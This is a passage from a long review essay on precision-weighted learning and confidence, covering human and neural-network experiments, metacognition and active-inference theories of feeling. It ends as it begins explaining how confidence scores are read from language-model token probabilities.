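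In Kalman terms, the first kind of location had a large $P$ and a small $r$, and the second had the reverse. The experimenters kept the total $P+r$ the same, so people's first errors at the two kinds of location were equally large on average. The best response still differed, because the first sighting was a better guide to the center at the first kind of location. People moved their cages further toward the first sighting there, and 53 people did the same in a second experiment. They must have learned from earlier visits how informative an error at each location was.

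People's learning rates fell during each visit, as the theory predicts, but in the first experiment the Kalman models fitted worst of the six models compared. The best model gave each type of location its own starting rate and then adjusted it according to the errors that person had experienced. So people change their learning rates in the predicted direction, but they don't necessarily compute the variances in the formula.

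Volatility matters in social situations too. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, paired 16 players with 16 advisers. The player bet on a lottery with known odds, while the adviser had better information but was sometimes paid to mislead. An HGF that tracked how changeable the adviser's intentions were explained the players' choices best of 12 models. In this model, the volatility estimate affected how fast players' beliefs about the advice changed. It also affected how decisively they acted on those beliefs, with more consistent choices when the adviser seemed stable. This second effect resembles policy precision.

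### Precision and prediction errors in the brain

Mathys and colleagues cite an imaging study in which activity in a dopamine-producing region tracked precision-weighted errors about outcomes, and activity in an acetylcholine-producing region tracked precision-weighted errors about probabilities. A precision-weighted error is an error multiplied by a weight, so these results can't show whether activity in either region reflected the error, the weight or both.

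Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing hierarchical prediction errors and precisions during an oddball task with volatility*, analyzed prediction errors and precisions separately. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 43 healthy adults who heard 1,800 high and low tones while doing a visual task. In stable phases, the probability of each tone stayed constant for at least 90 tones, and in volatile phases it changed more often. The brain normally responds more strongly to a tone that breaks a pattern. This extra response was smaller in the volatile phases, when a broken pattern was less surprising.

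The researchers ran the tones through an HGF and found brain activity that followed both its errors and its precision ratios from one tone to the next. Activity related to errors about the tones peaked 137 milliseconds after a tone began, and activity related to the corresponding precision ratio peaked at 117 milliseconds. At the volatility level, the peaks came at 141 milliseconds for the errors and 207 for the precision ratio.

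The theory requires separate signals for errors and weights, but finding them is indirect evidence that the brain multiplies the two. The participants made no decisions about the tones, so Charlton and colleagues could not fit the model to anyone's behavior. Instead, they simulated an ideal learner and used its estimates for everyone. The recordings show that brain activity varies with quantities in the model, but not that changing the precision signal would change what a person learned.

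### Networks that acquire their own learning rates

Researchers can test that kind of causal claim much more easily in artificial networks, because they can change the networks' internal activity directly. The most relevant experiments use recurrent networks, in which activity at one step feeds into the next. Such a network can remember and respond to recent events even if its connection weights never change.

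Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used reward to train recurrent networks to choose between two options. Training ran for 40,000 episodes of 200 choices each, with stable and volatile periods. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on a version of the task that Behrens and colleagues had given people. At each step, a network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the sizes of the rewards on offer, but no information about how volatile the task was.

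The frozen networks still learned within each episode which option was better, and learned faster in volatile periods than in stable ones. The activity of about 37% of their units tracked the task's volatility. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, because a learning process that adjusts the weights produces a second one that works through the network's activity.

Training adjusted the networks' weights with a learning rate of 0.00005. The rates that the researchers inferred from the networks' choices were orders of magnitude larger, and they scale changes to an estimate rather than to weights. The training rate was the same in stable and volatile periods, so it can't explain why the inferred rates differed between them. The networks learned to adjust their rates because doing so brought more reward in the episodes they trained on.

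Wang and colleagues did not test whether the volatility signal caused the faster learning. Those 37% of units might have tracked volatility without affecting learning. In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) changed a similar signal inside a network and measured the effect.

Their networks received sequences of 0s and 1s and had to predict the probability that the next symbol would be a 1. The true probability stayed constant between random jumps to new values, which occurred on average once every 75 symbols. Each network had only 11 recurrent units, with gates that let the activity of some units multiply that of others. The researchers trained the networks only to predict the next symbol, then froze the weights and tested the networks on new sequences.

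These small networks reached 99% of the performance of the optimal Bayesian solution, on a scale where 0% is chance. A rule with a constant learning rate fell short by about ten times as much. Each network's effective learning rate, the change in its prediction divided by the prediction error, rose sharply after a jump in the true probability and then fell again, closely matching the optimal solution.

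Foucault and Meyniel then looked for precision in the networks' activity by fitting a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units' activity, to the precision of the optimal solution's belief. On new sequences, the readout's correlation with the optimal precision was typically 0.82. When the readout showed low precision, the network's effective learning rate for the next symbol tended to be high (a correlation of −0.79, compared with −0.88 for the optimal solution). The theory predicts a negative correlation because the precision of the current belief is in the denominator of the HGF's ratio.

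To test whether the signal had an effect, they shifted the network's activity in a direction that changed the precision readout but not the current prediction, so the next prediction error was the same as it would have been without the shift. The effective learning rate still changed in the predicted direction, in proportion to the change in precision. A shift that only pushed predictions toward 1 would not explain this well, because it would raise the measured learning rate after a 1 and lower it after a 0, and these effects would largely cancel out over many sequences.

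This is close to the belief-change test from the first section, and the networks' precision signal passes it. The signal was also available before the update it affected, and it concerned the precision of the network's estimate rather than the chance that a particular answer was correct.

The experiment shows that a network can learn precision-weighted updating without a built-in precision term. The researchers trained the networks only to predict, with no target for precision and no reward for representing it. To predict well in a world with sudden changes, a network has to revise its estimates quickly at some times and slowly at others, and the networks developed a signal that controls the speed of revision. This signal changed what the networks learned about a sequence but did not change their weights. How weights change when language models are trained is a separate matter.

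The networks could also represent more than one precision at a time. In another task, the probability of a 1 depended on whether the previous symbol was a 0 or a 1, so the networks had two hidden probabilities to track. Only one mattered for any given prediction, but Foucault and Meyniel could read out estimates of both, along with the precision of each. These precisions correlated with the optimal ones at 0.77 and 0.76. Each probability needed its own precision because a run of 1s provides evidence about what follows a 1 but none about what follows a 0.

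When the researchers removed the gates, the connections between different units, or the training of the recurrent weights, performance fell and changing the precision readout no longer had a significant effect on the learning rate. In networks without gates, the precision readout could not vary much independently of the prediction. Even with 1,000 units, these networks reached only 97.6% of optimal performance, and the researchers estimated that matching the 11-unit networks with gates would take more than 10,000 units. Gates probably help because they provide the multiplication needed to weight an error by its precision.

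## How people's confidence reports relate to precision

Foucault and Meyniel had to use a fitted formula to extract precision from their networks' activity, but an experimenter can ask people how sure they are. The answers don't reliably show how much weight a person gives to evidence, because confidence reports depend on other things besides precision, and people can report confidence accurately while behaving as though they had ignored it.

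### One signal or two

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several models of how people judge their own choices. In the simplest, called first-order, the same signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 21 or 23 degrees, and a person has to say whether it is cool or warm. They say "warm" if their thermometer reads above 22 and "cool" if it reads below. If the reading is $x$ and the thermometer's precision is $\lambda$, Bayes' rule gives the probability $c$ that the choice is correct:

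$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = 2\lambda\,|x-22|$$

The two factors in this formula are precision and the reading's distance from 22. A reading of 21.5 from a thermometer with a precision of 1 makes the person 73% confident in "cool", and so does a reading of 21 from a thermometer with a precision of 0.5.

In this model, confidence can never fall below 50%, because a reading that favored "warm" would have made the person say "warm". But people often know they have pressed the wrong button as soon as they press it, so their confidence in a response can be below 50%.

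More evidence can make a person doubt a choice. If they look at the thermometer again and it reads 23.5, their confidence in "cool" should drop to 12%. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. In this model, people can detect their errors, but only by using evidence that did not inform the choice.

In a second-order model, a person evaluates their choice using a partly separate signal. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's performance. Suppose a friend has their own thermometer, also with a precision of 1 and with independent errors. It reads 23.5, and the friend hears the person say "cool". The friend's reading favors "warm" by about 20 to 1. But the friend knows that the person is right 84% of the time, so hearing "cool" favors "cool" by about 5 to 1. Together these favor "warm" by about 4 to 1, so the friend gives "cool" a 21% chance of being right.

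In the second-order model, the person and the friend stand for parts of the same brain. The evaluating signal can already be there when someone commits to a choice, so they can detect an error immediately, without new evidence from the world.

In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) describe people starting to correct errors within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the wrong response. Fleming and Daw think that such fast error detection may require a parallel signal. Yeung and Summerfield also note that people sometimes correct errors without being aware of them, and that deliberately signaling an error takes much longer than correcting it.

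The second signal helps only if it differs from the first. If both thermometers always gave the same reading, the friend could never catch a mistake, however precise the thermometers were. When Fleming and Daw made the two signals more strongly correlated in a simulation, the model's confidence distinguished its correct choices from its errors less well, although its choices were as accurate and its confidence signal as precise as before.

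The model also predicts that making a choice affects confidence. If the friend's thermometer reads exactly 22, it gives no evidence either way, but the friend should still be 84% confident in the person's choice because the person is usually right. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two experiments that support this prediction. In both, people's confidence better distinguished correct choices from incorrect ones when they had information about their own action. Precision should not depend on the choice in this way, because saying "cool" doesn't make the thermometer more reliable.

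### Confidence as the precision of evidence

Yeung and Summerfield propose a closer connection, in which the brain tracks both the average of the incoming evidence and its precision, and confidence is this precision. They define precision as the inverse of the standard deviation rather than of the variance, which doesn't change which evidence counts as more precise. They object that most models of confidence need a definite moment of choice before evaluation can begin. That suits pressing a button, but a cyclist on a winding road makes continual small adjustments, and can feel less sure of them when it starts to rain. Yeung and Summerfield call their idea speculative, but it makes the testable prediction that confidence should depend more on how variable the evidence is than on how strong it is on average.

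Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017), in *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, tested this with 20 people, who judged whether eight colored shapes were redder or bluer on average. The researchers made the task harder by moving the average color toward purple or by making the colors more varied. They adjusted the colors so that a varied set with a clear average was about as hard overall as a uniform set of purplish shapes.

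People were less confident about the varied sets, even though they made slightly fewer errors on them (11.9%, compared with 14.9% for the purplish ones). Across all conditions, variability had a larger effect on confidence than average color, with standardized weights of −0.31 and 0.19. This supports the prediction, but average color would have had no effect if confidence were only precision. Boldt and colleagues conclude that people combine several cues to judge their confidence.

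*The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen, 2016) found that noise can instead increase confidence. People and monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. In some displays, the strength of the motion fluctuated from one video frame to the next, while its average stayed the same. Although this made the evidence less precise, both species decided faster and were more confident at levels of difficulty where their accuracy hardly changed.

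Zylberberg and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Noise makes the total move away from its starting point faster, and in the model, fast movement counts as a sign of strong evidence. The thermometer formula can produce a similar effect. A noisier thermometer gives more readings far from 22, and a person who still assumes the old precision finds those readings convincing.

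The two results are compatible if confidence depends on how precise people believe the evidence is. It is easy to see that eight colors don't match, but much harder to notice a fluctuation between video frames. An observer who misses the extra noise would not lower their estimate of precision, so they would have no reason to be less confident.

### Expecting a clear signal

If confidence depends on estimated precision, changing what people expect should change their confidence even when the evidence stays the same. Olawole-Scott and Yon tested this in three online experiments with moving dots. The color of the dots showed whether the motion was likely to be strong or weak, but the researchers did not tell participants this. In the first 160 trials of the first experiment, one color always came with strong motion (52% of the dots moved together) and the other with weak motion (4%). On half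 of the next 400 trials, the motion was of medium strength whatever the color.

The 34 participants in the first experiment said they were confident, rather than guessing, on 71% of medium-motion trials when the color suggested strong motion and on 64% when it suggested weak motion. The average difference was about half the standard deviation of the participants' differences ($d_z = 0.52$). In a second experiment, with 34 new participants and medium motion that was harder to judge, the figures were 46% and 42% ($d_z = 0.36$). Accuracy did not differ significantly in either experiment.

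In the third experiment, 62 people rated how clear the medium motion looked, without judging its direction on those trials. This tested whether participants had formed a belief about the signal or had only learned that they usually did well with one color. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating was 0.60 when they expected strong motion and 0.58 when they expected weak motion ($d_z = 0.47$). The difference is small, but it suggests that expectations affected how clear the signal seemed as well as how people rated their performance. A simple model that averaged the expected and actual strength of the motion reproduced the effect.

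This task could not show whether expectations changed the weight people gave to the evidence, so the unchanged accuracy does not mean that expectations affected only the reports. In the formula above, doubling $\lambda$ makes a person more confident but never turns "cool" into "warm". Likewise, if left and right are equally likely, someone who overestimates the precision of the dots will make the same choices as someone who estimates it correctly. The experiment could detect a change in weight only if people had something to weigh the evidence against, such as a prior belief that the dots usually move left. Olawole-Scott and Yon say it is unclear whether expected precision also changes lower-level perception.

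### Confidence in a value and in a choice

People can also report how sure they are of an estimate, and these reports are much closer to precision. Researchers have studied this in tasks where people learn how much each of two options pays, as with two slot machines. Value confidence is how sure someone is of a machine's average payout, while decision confidence is how sure they are that they picked the better machine.

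This is the earlier distinction between certainty and confidence, applied to payouts. If both machines pay 50, give or take 1, value confidence should be high, but the player has no basis for choosing between them.

In one experiment, 21 people watched payouts from two options, estimated the average of the option they had just seen and rated their confidence in the estimate. The best of the models compared treated confidence as the inverse of the standard deviation of a Bayesian learner's belief about the average, and it best described an estimated 60% of participants. Two further experiments, with 62 and 60 people, tested whether confidence simply rises with the number of payouts seen, whatever their size. Participants saw 100 payouts from each option, but the payouts were more widely scattered for some options than for others. People were less confident about the more scattered options,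 which the number of payouts cannot explain. The Bayesian model best described an estimated 94% and 96% of participants in these two experiments.

The same approach worked less well for decision confidence. Three groups of 30, 29 and 30 people chose between two options and rated how sure they were that they had picked the better one. The Bayesian probability of being correct matched their confidence fairly well when they were right, but they were more confident in their wrong choices than it predicted. A hybrid model, which added general certainty about the values to the probability of being correct, fitted better in two groups and tied in the third. It fitted better for 65 of the 89 participants.

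People who had learned a lot about both options tended to feel surer of their choice, even when it was wrong. Reported confidence therefore partly reflected precision, but this didn't make it a better guide to whether the choice was right. People who relied more on the probability of being correct made better choices, and their confidence better distinguished right choices from wrong ones.

Value confidence also appeared to influence behavior. In all three groups, a model fitted people's choices better when it assumed that they chose the option with the higher estimated value more consistently as their value confidence grew. This effect resembles that of policy precision. But the researchers calculated value confidence from the payouts people had seen, and did not show that people's own ratings of it control their choices.

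### Confidence and later learning

In *Brain networks for confidence weighting and hierarchical inference during probabilistic learning*, Meyniel and Dehaene (2017) asked whether people's confidence in an estimate affects how much they change it. While in a brain scanner, 21 people followed sequences made up of two sounds or two symbols, A and B. They had to learn how likely each was to follow an A and how likely each was to follow a B. These probabilities jumped to new values at unpredictable times. Occasionally, the participants rated their confidence in their current estimate.

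Participants' confidence ratings rose and fell with the confidence of an ideal Bayesian learner that saw the same sequences. Participants also kept separate track of their confidence in the two probabilities. After an A, for instance, their rating mainly followed how well they should have known what comes after an A.

Meyniel and Dehaene also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people had reported their probability estimates. The ideal learner, which adjusts its learning rate to its confidence, explained these estimates better than a fixed-rate rule, with odds of 19 to 1 in its favor. Brain activity followed surprise in one region and confidence in another. A third region, the right inferior frontal gyrus, was more active when surprise was high and when confidence was low, as expected of a signal for how much to update an estimate.

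Meyniel and Dehaene suggest that confidence "may serve as a gate for incoming information", which is the role of precision in the Kalman filter. But they compared brain activity with the ideal learner's confidence, not with people's ratings. The same estimate of precision may influence both the ratings and the updates, without the ratings or the feeling behind them affecting the updates.

They also warn against confusing confidence in a learned probability with confidence in the next outcome. After a thousand tosses, someone can be very sure that a coin is fair and still be only 50% sure that the next toss will be heads.

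Confidence might also affect learning in a way that has little to do with precision. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) trained 29 people to judge the tilt of faint striped patches without ever telling them whether they were right (*Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*). The participants still learned to judge fainter patches than before, but only for the type of tilt they had practiced, and the benefit was still detectable ten weeks later.

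Guggenmos and colleagues propose that people used their own confidence as feedback. In their model, the teaching signal is the difference between current confidence $c$ and the confidence the person has come to expect, $\bar{c}$:

$$\delta_c = c - \bar{c}$$

The model strengthens the connections that led to a percept when someone is more confident than usual, and weakens them when they are less confident. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area that responds to unexpected rewards, followed $\delta_c$. People with a stronger relationship between the two tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.40 on the left side of the brain and only a trend on the right. This evidence is modest, and the study did not manipulate confidence to see whether learning changed.

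In this model, confidence replaces the reward error and determines both the direction and size of learning, while precision only determines how much an existing error counts. The two can even have opposite effects. Unusually high confidence in an estimate should make a Kalman filter change it less, but the same confidence in a percept makes this model change its connections more. An effect of confidence on learning is therefore not enough to show that confidence works as precision.

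### Accurate reports without matching behavior

Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, found a group of people whose confidence reports matched those of an ideal learner but who did not learn like one. If reported confidence controlled learning, their learning should have matched too. The study tested 24 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 25 people without it. Participants placed a bucket on a ring to catch a particle fired from the center, and rated their confidence before seeing where it landed. The particles landed around an average position that occasionally jumped.

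On average, people with OCD moved the bucket 52% of the way toward the latest particle, compared with 31% for the others. Yet confidence changed in the same way in both groups, falling after a jump and recovering as new particles landed, much like the confidence of a near-optimal Bayesian learner. Changes in confidence were also less closely related to bucket movements in people with OCD, with a regression weight of 0.05 compared with 0.12 for the others.

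Moving a bucket is an action, so these learning rates don't directly measure belief. The people with OCD may have weighted the evidence properly but then moved the bucket too far. Vaghi and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, that patients had an accurate model of the task but did not use it to guide their actions. Either way, the confidence ratings alone would have given a researcher no reason to expect the two groups to behave differently.

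It is less clear whether this pattern is typical of OCD. *Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* describes a similar result in adolescents, although one analysis suggested that the patients' confidence responded too little to their errors. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* did not find a weaker link between confidence and action in more compulsive people, and it cites two small patient studies that did not find one either. These studies may have been too small to detect it, and the reminder task did not require people to learn from trial to trial.

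People's confidence reports therefore depend partly on precision, but an accurate report doesn't establish that confidence controls how much they learn. Showing that would take a belief-change test. Olawole-Scott and Yon did the first half of one when they used color to raise people's confidence about dots whose motion was identical. The second half would test whether the same colors change how easily people abandon an expectation of leftward motion when the dots contradict it.

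## Precision on a system's predictions about itself

A person's own senses and thoughts can be unreliable too, and estimating how unreliable they are is one kind of metacognition. Suppose the person who guessed 20 degrees, read 26 on the noisy thermometer and settled on 21.2 then realizes that they have a fever. They should now trust their own sense of temperature less. If the standard deviation of their guess rises from 2 to 8 and the thermometer is as reliable as before, the same reading should move them to 24.8.

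Active inference treats a system's beliefs about itself like its other beliefs. The system estimates the current reliability of its own processing from evidence, as a hidden state, just as it estimates the temperature. A higher level of its model infers how reliable a lower level currently is, and this inference sets the precision of the lower level's signals. Sandved-Smith and Bogotá use the term "parametric depth" for a model's ability to form beliefs about the parameters of its own modeling.

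In Granier and colleagues' cortical model, higher areas predict the precision of lower ones from their representations of things in the world, such as a forest or a city. The models in this section add states that represent the system's own condition, such as "distracted".

### Noticing that the mind has wandered

*Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) models someone trying to keep their attention on an object. The lowest level of the model infers the state of the object from sensations. The second level represents whether attention is focused or distracted, and this attentional state sets the sensory precision at the lowest level. The third level represents meta-awareness, the capacity to notice what is on one's mind. It sets the precision of the signals from which the second level infers the attentional state.

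In the earlier example of the lamp that is usually red in warm rooms, sensory precision might be 2 when the person is focused and 0.5 when they are distracted. The lamp is equally red in both cases, but it has less effect on what the person believes when they are distracted.

To recover, the system first has to infer that it is distracted. Suppose stray thoughts occur at 80% of moments when it is distracted and 20% of moments when it isn't, and it starts out 10% sure that it is distracted. With high meta-awareness, which gives stray thoughts a precision of 2, one stray thought raises that probability to 64%. With low meta-awareness and a precision of 0.5, one stray thought raises it only to 18%, and it takes four to reach 64%. The less aware system therefore stays distracted for longer.

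The model then selects an attention policy, much as an agent might select where to move its eyes. Because the task requires focus, the inference "I am distracted" favors redirecting attention to the object, and returning to the focused state restores sensory precision.

Sandved-Smith and colleagues designed the attentional state in their model to work as precision. Their simulation shows that the model's parts are enough to produce mind-wandering and recovery. They left fitting the model to people's reports, behavior and brain activity for later work, so the simulation is not yet evidence that human attention works this way.

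Redirecting attention is a mental action. *The Problem of Mental Action*, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, focuses on mental actions that improve what a person knows without moving the body, such as doing a sum in one's head. Pezzulo's (2018) commentary on the paper compares these with physical actions that gather information. Someone who has to leave the keys inside when checking out of a rented apartment can close the door at once, go through their luggage in their head, or search the rooms again. The mental check is faster than the search but misses more. To choose well, a system would have to predict how each option would change its own uncertainty, so Pezzulo concludes that it would need a model of its own inference.

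Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026), in *Awareness of being*, object that many earlier accounts of mindfulness set precision by hand to suit their hypotheses. Their agent is a recurrent neural network that learned from 100,000 steps of random exploration in a simulated space containing food. Its senses became noisier when its energy level was too low or too high. After training, its precision adjusted automatically as it minimized free energy, and at rest its attention shifted between its current energy level and imagined movements.

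A further parameter, $W$, controls how closely the network keeps to its prior beliefs:

$$F = \text{precision-weighted sensory error} + W \times \text{departure from prior beliefs}$$

Dividing the whole sum by $W$ does not change where its minimum lies, so raising $W$ works like lowering the precision of all the sensory errors at once. Idei and colleagues manipulated $W$ themselves, and could keep the agent's attention on its present energy level even when almost no error remained. *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* describes a related network that adjusts this parameter by a rule. The parameter tends to switch to a high value when the network's recent errors are very small, which makes the network rely on its own predictions, and tends to switch back when the errors are large, which makes it rely on sensory input again.

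### Transparent and opaque representations

In his self-model theory, Metzinger tries to explain why people feel in direct contact with the world and with themselves, although their brains construct both experiences. He argues that most conscious representations are transparent, meaning that people experience what is represented without experiencing the representation as a representation. A representation is opaque when a person can attend to the process that constructs it, and so experiences its content as made by their own mind. Deliberate thoughts are usually opaque, while dreams are usually transparent unless the dreamer is lucid and experiences the dream as a dream.

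A transparent representation can be inaccurate, as when a hallucination feels completely real. Knowing that a representation is constructed doesn't necessarily make it opaque. Someone who reads Metzinger and becomes convinced that their brain constructs the room they see can still just see a room.

In *‘Seeing the Dark’*, Limanowski and Friston (2018) explain the difference between transparent and opaque representations in terms of precision. They propose that attending to one's own mind consists of sending predictions of precision down the hierarchy. A representation can become opaque if a higher level can predict the precision of the errors below it and adjust that precision. This takes effort, so they expect representations to be transparent by default.

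Their proposal concerns control over precision, so a percept's precision alone doesn't determine whether it is transparent or opaque. They note that paying more attention to a hallucination doesn't necessarily make it seem more or less real. They also exclude local adjustments, such as a visual area adapting to contrast, because no higher level has predicted the precision.

Limanowski and Friston argue that beliefs about one's own actions can never become opaque. A policy already includes expectations about how precise its consequences will be. To choose how much confidence to place in a policy, a system would need a policy about policies, then another about that one, and so on forever. In their example, the brain suppresses the blur caused by a rapid eye movement, and a person can't decide to see the blur while making the movement.

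The regress shows that deliberate control has to stop somewhere. Active inference models infer policy precision, or how reliable a system's policies are, without using a further policy to choose it. So even if Limanowski and Friston are right that a system cannot choose this confidence, it could still track it. They call their proposal an initial attempt and suggest testing parts of it by using virtual reality to change how real an experience seems while recording brain activity.

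### Feelings about one's own performance

Some theorists use changes in policy precision to explain valence, the quality that makes an experience feel good or bad. In one model of this kind, an agent estimates how much confidence its model of action deserves. A rise in that confidence acts as positive affect, and a fall acts as negative affect. The size of the change depends on a quantity called affective charge:

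$$AC = (\pi_0 - \pi)\cdot G$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of the policies before and after an observation, and $G$ contains their expected free energies, which are lower for better policies.

Suppose again that opening the window scores 1 and leaving it shut scores 2, and that the agent starts out 73% likely to open it. The average score is 1.27. If an observation raises the probability of opening to 90%, the average falls to 1.10 and the affective charge is +0.17. If the observation lowers the probability to 50%, the average rises to 1.50 and the charge is −0.23. The sign of the charge distinguishes good surprises from bad ones, which an error's size alone would not do.

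The modelers simulated an agent that had to learn the context in a T-shaped maze and then adjust when the context reversed. The agent kept an estimate of its own valence and used it to set its confidence in advance. After bad surprises, it would act less decisively on its next attempt. *Feeling our place in the world* extends the idea to self-esteem by linking positive valence to accurate predictions of one's own actions.

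An earlier account, *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013), defines valence as the rate at which free energy falls and connects it to learning. When sensations increasingly violate an agent's expectations, valence is negative and the learning rate rises. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent whose model has begun to fail has reason both to act less decisively and to learn faster.

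In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) apply similar ideas to feelings about one's own thinking, such as the feeling of knowing, the feeling of confidence and the tip-of-the-tongue feeling. Contestants on the British quiz show *University Challenge* often press the buzzer before they recall the answer, because they feel that they know it. A student whose exam penalizes wrong answers may use the feeling of confidence to decide whether to leave a question blank. Fernández Velasco and Loev distinguish these automatic feelings from metacognitive judgments, which people reach through deliberate inference.

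On their account, changes inside the body serve as cues to how a mental process is going. The brain uses these cues to predict how quickly prediction error will fall, and the expected rate determines the valence of the resulting feeling. The feeling also guides what the person does next, such as searching memory for longer or giving up.

They cite evidence that these feelings involve the body. When people read three words with a hidden connection, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam" (the sea), their smiling muscles become more active than when the words are unrelated. In a memory test, a seat vibration too faint to notice made people more likely to say that they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. Images associated with disgust, which people didn't consciously see, changed their confidence about which way dots were moving. These experiments show that bodily signals can influence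 people's judgments about their own minds, but not that the signals predict how fast error will fall.

That rate is also different from precision. Someone whose errors shrink from 6 degrees to 4 and then to 2 is making rapid progress, and on this account should feel good about it. Someone whose errors stay at 1 degree is making no progress, although their smaller errors imply a higher precision. The first person can therefore feel good about their progress even though their estimates are worse than the second person's.

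### The claim that precision is felt

The accounts so far describe how a system might monitor itself. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) make the stronger claim that "inferred precision is felt uncertainty" and that adjusting precision is consciousness itself.

Solms and Friston start from an organism's need to keep certain quantities within narrow limits to survive, such as a core body temperature of 36.5 to 37.5°C. Leaving these limits is bad for the organism and returning to them is good. Automatic responses such as sweating can correct small deviations, but larger ones require voluntary action, such as finding shade. In unfamiliar surroundings the organism has no prepared response, so it must judge from moment to moment which needs and which evidence matter most. It does this through precision weighting, and Solms and Friston identify feeling with this process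 as the organism itself undergoes it. On their account, the organism feels bad as uncertainty about its needs rises and good as it falls.

They support this with evidence about the brainstem. Small injuries to its arousal systems can eliminate consciousness, while children born without a cerebral cortex still show pleasure and distress. The same systems release neuromodulators, which many theorists think control precision. This is evidence that the arousal systems matter for consciousness, but it doesn't show that precision is the reason, because these systems do many other things.

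Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, puts consciousness elsewhere in the model. He attributes it to a system's estimate of how predictably its actions will bring about the outcomes it needs, over timescales from a single movement to its prospects in general. The accounts therefore require different things of a system:

| Account | What the system must estimate | What the estimate must affect | Does it need a body to regulate? |
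|---|---|---|---|
| Sandved-Smith and colleagues, on meta-awareness | Its own attentional state | Precision of perception | No |
| Limanowski and Friston, on opacity | Precision of errors at lower levels | Weight of those errors | Not for opacity itself |
| Affective charge, on valence | Confidence in its model of action | Policy precision | No |
| Fernández Velasco and Loev, on metacognitive feelings | How fast error will fall | Mental and bodily action | Yes, for the cues |
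| Solms and Friston, on consciousness | Precision of errors, especially about vital needs | Which needs guide voluntary action | Yes |
| Deane, on consciousness | Predictability of the outcomes of its actions | Choice of policy | Yes, in living systems |

Under every account, the estimate must change what the system does next, so a score that only describes the system would meet none of these requirements, however accurate it was.

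### Whether such a system has to be conscious

One objection is that a control loop could have all these parts and feel nothing. The network that changes its $W$ when its errors cross a threshold works much like a thermostat. Adding a second level that monitors the first, or a battery that the system has to keep charged, would make the loop more elaborate but would not explain why it should experience anything.

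Solms agrees that thermostats are not conscious, and points out that the human body regulates blood pressure without feeling. He restricts his claim to complex organisms that must choose in situations they could not predict. Solms and Friston likewise say it is easy to imagine an organism or machine whose fixed precisions make all its responses automatic. This excludes simple loops, but a more flexible loop might still feel nothing.

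In their second reply to that case, they concede that evolution might have found a way to do the same job without feeling, but argue that this doesn't show that vertebrates do it that way. They say that many animals walk on legs even though walking doesn't necessarily require them. The comparison works as a defense of their claim about vertebrates. But if the same job could be done without feeling, then finding a system that does the job is not enough to show that it feels. This is a problem for a paper that aims to give "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling".

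Solms also argues that the objection arises because philosophers start with vision, which can happen unconsciously. It makes sense to ask why seeing doesn't go on "in the dark", but he thinks it makes no sense to ask this about feeling, because nobody has an unfelt feeling. This is true of anything that deserves the name "feeling". But critics can accept everything he says about feelings and still deny that adjusting the precision of signals about bodily needs counts as feeling, so that claim needs its own argument.

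Deane discusses a related objection to predictive processing, the "other systems argument". A theory of consciousness should indicate which systems besides awake humans are conscious, and critics say predictive processing doesn't, because it doesn't specify which computations matter. Deane responds by specifying one, the estimate of control in the table. To apply it to animals and artificial systems, he proposes looking for complex forms of sensory attenuation, in which a system turns down the signals its own actions cause. This makes the theory more specific, but attenuation would be evidence of a detailed self-model, and wouldn't persuade someone who doubts that such a model has to be conscious.

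Solms and Friston take a more restrictive view of machines, holding that non-living systems don't evaluate their own states in the relevant way because they don't have to minimize free energy to go on existing. The agent that Idei and colleagues built is hard to classify by this criterion. It tracks an energy level, its senses get worse when that level is abnormal, and its precision adjusts without anyone setting it, but it would still exist if its simulated energy ran out.

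## How confidence scores are taken from language models

Language models calculate probabilities whenever they produce text, so a researcher has many quantities to choose from when measuring confidence. A model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

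$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". Researchers have four common ways to score that answer, and some of them can affect which answer the person gets.

### Answer-token probability

The simplest method needs only the original question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the researcher records the probability of "Canberra", say 0.8. This is called log-probability confidence because researchers usually work with the logarithm. Recording the probability can't change the answer, since the model calculates it anyway.

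When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined into one score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. One adds the tokens' log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. The other averages the log-probabilities, so that long answers don't get lower scores just because they have more tokens.

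Suppose "Sydney" is a single token with a probability of 0.5, while "Canberra" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Once the scores are converted back to probabilities, adding the log probabilities favors Sydney by 0.5 to 0.4, while averaging them favors Canberra by 0.63 to 0.5. If these are the only options and the researcher rescales the scores to sum to one, both rules give a confidence of 0.56, but in different answers. In multiple-choice tests that score each option this way, the choice of rule can therefore affect the answer as well as the confidence.

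### Asking the model about its answer

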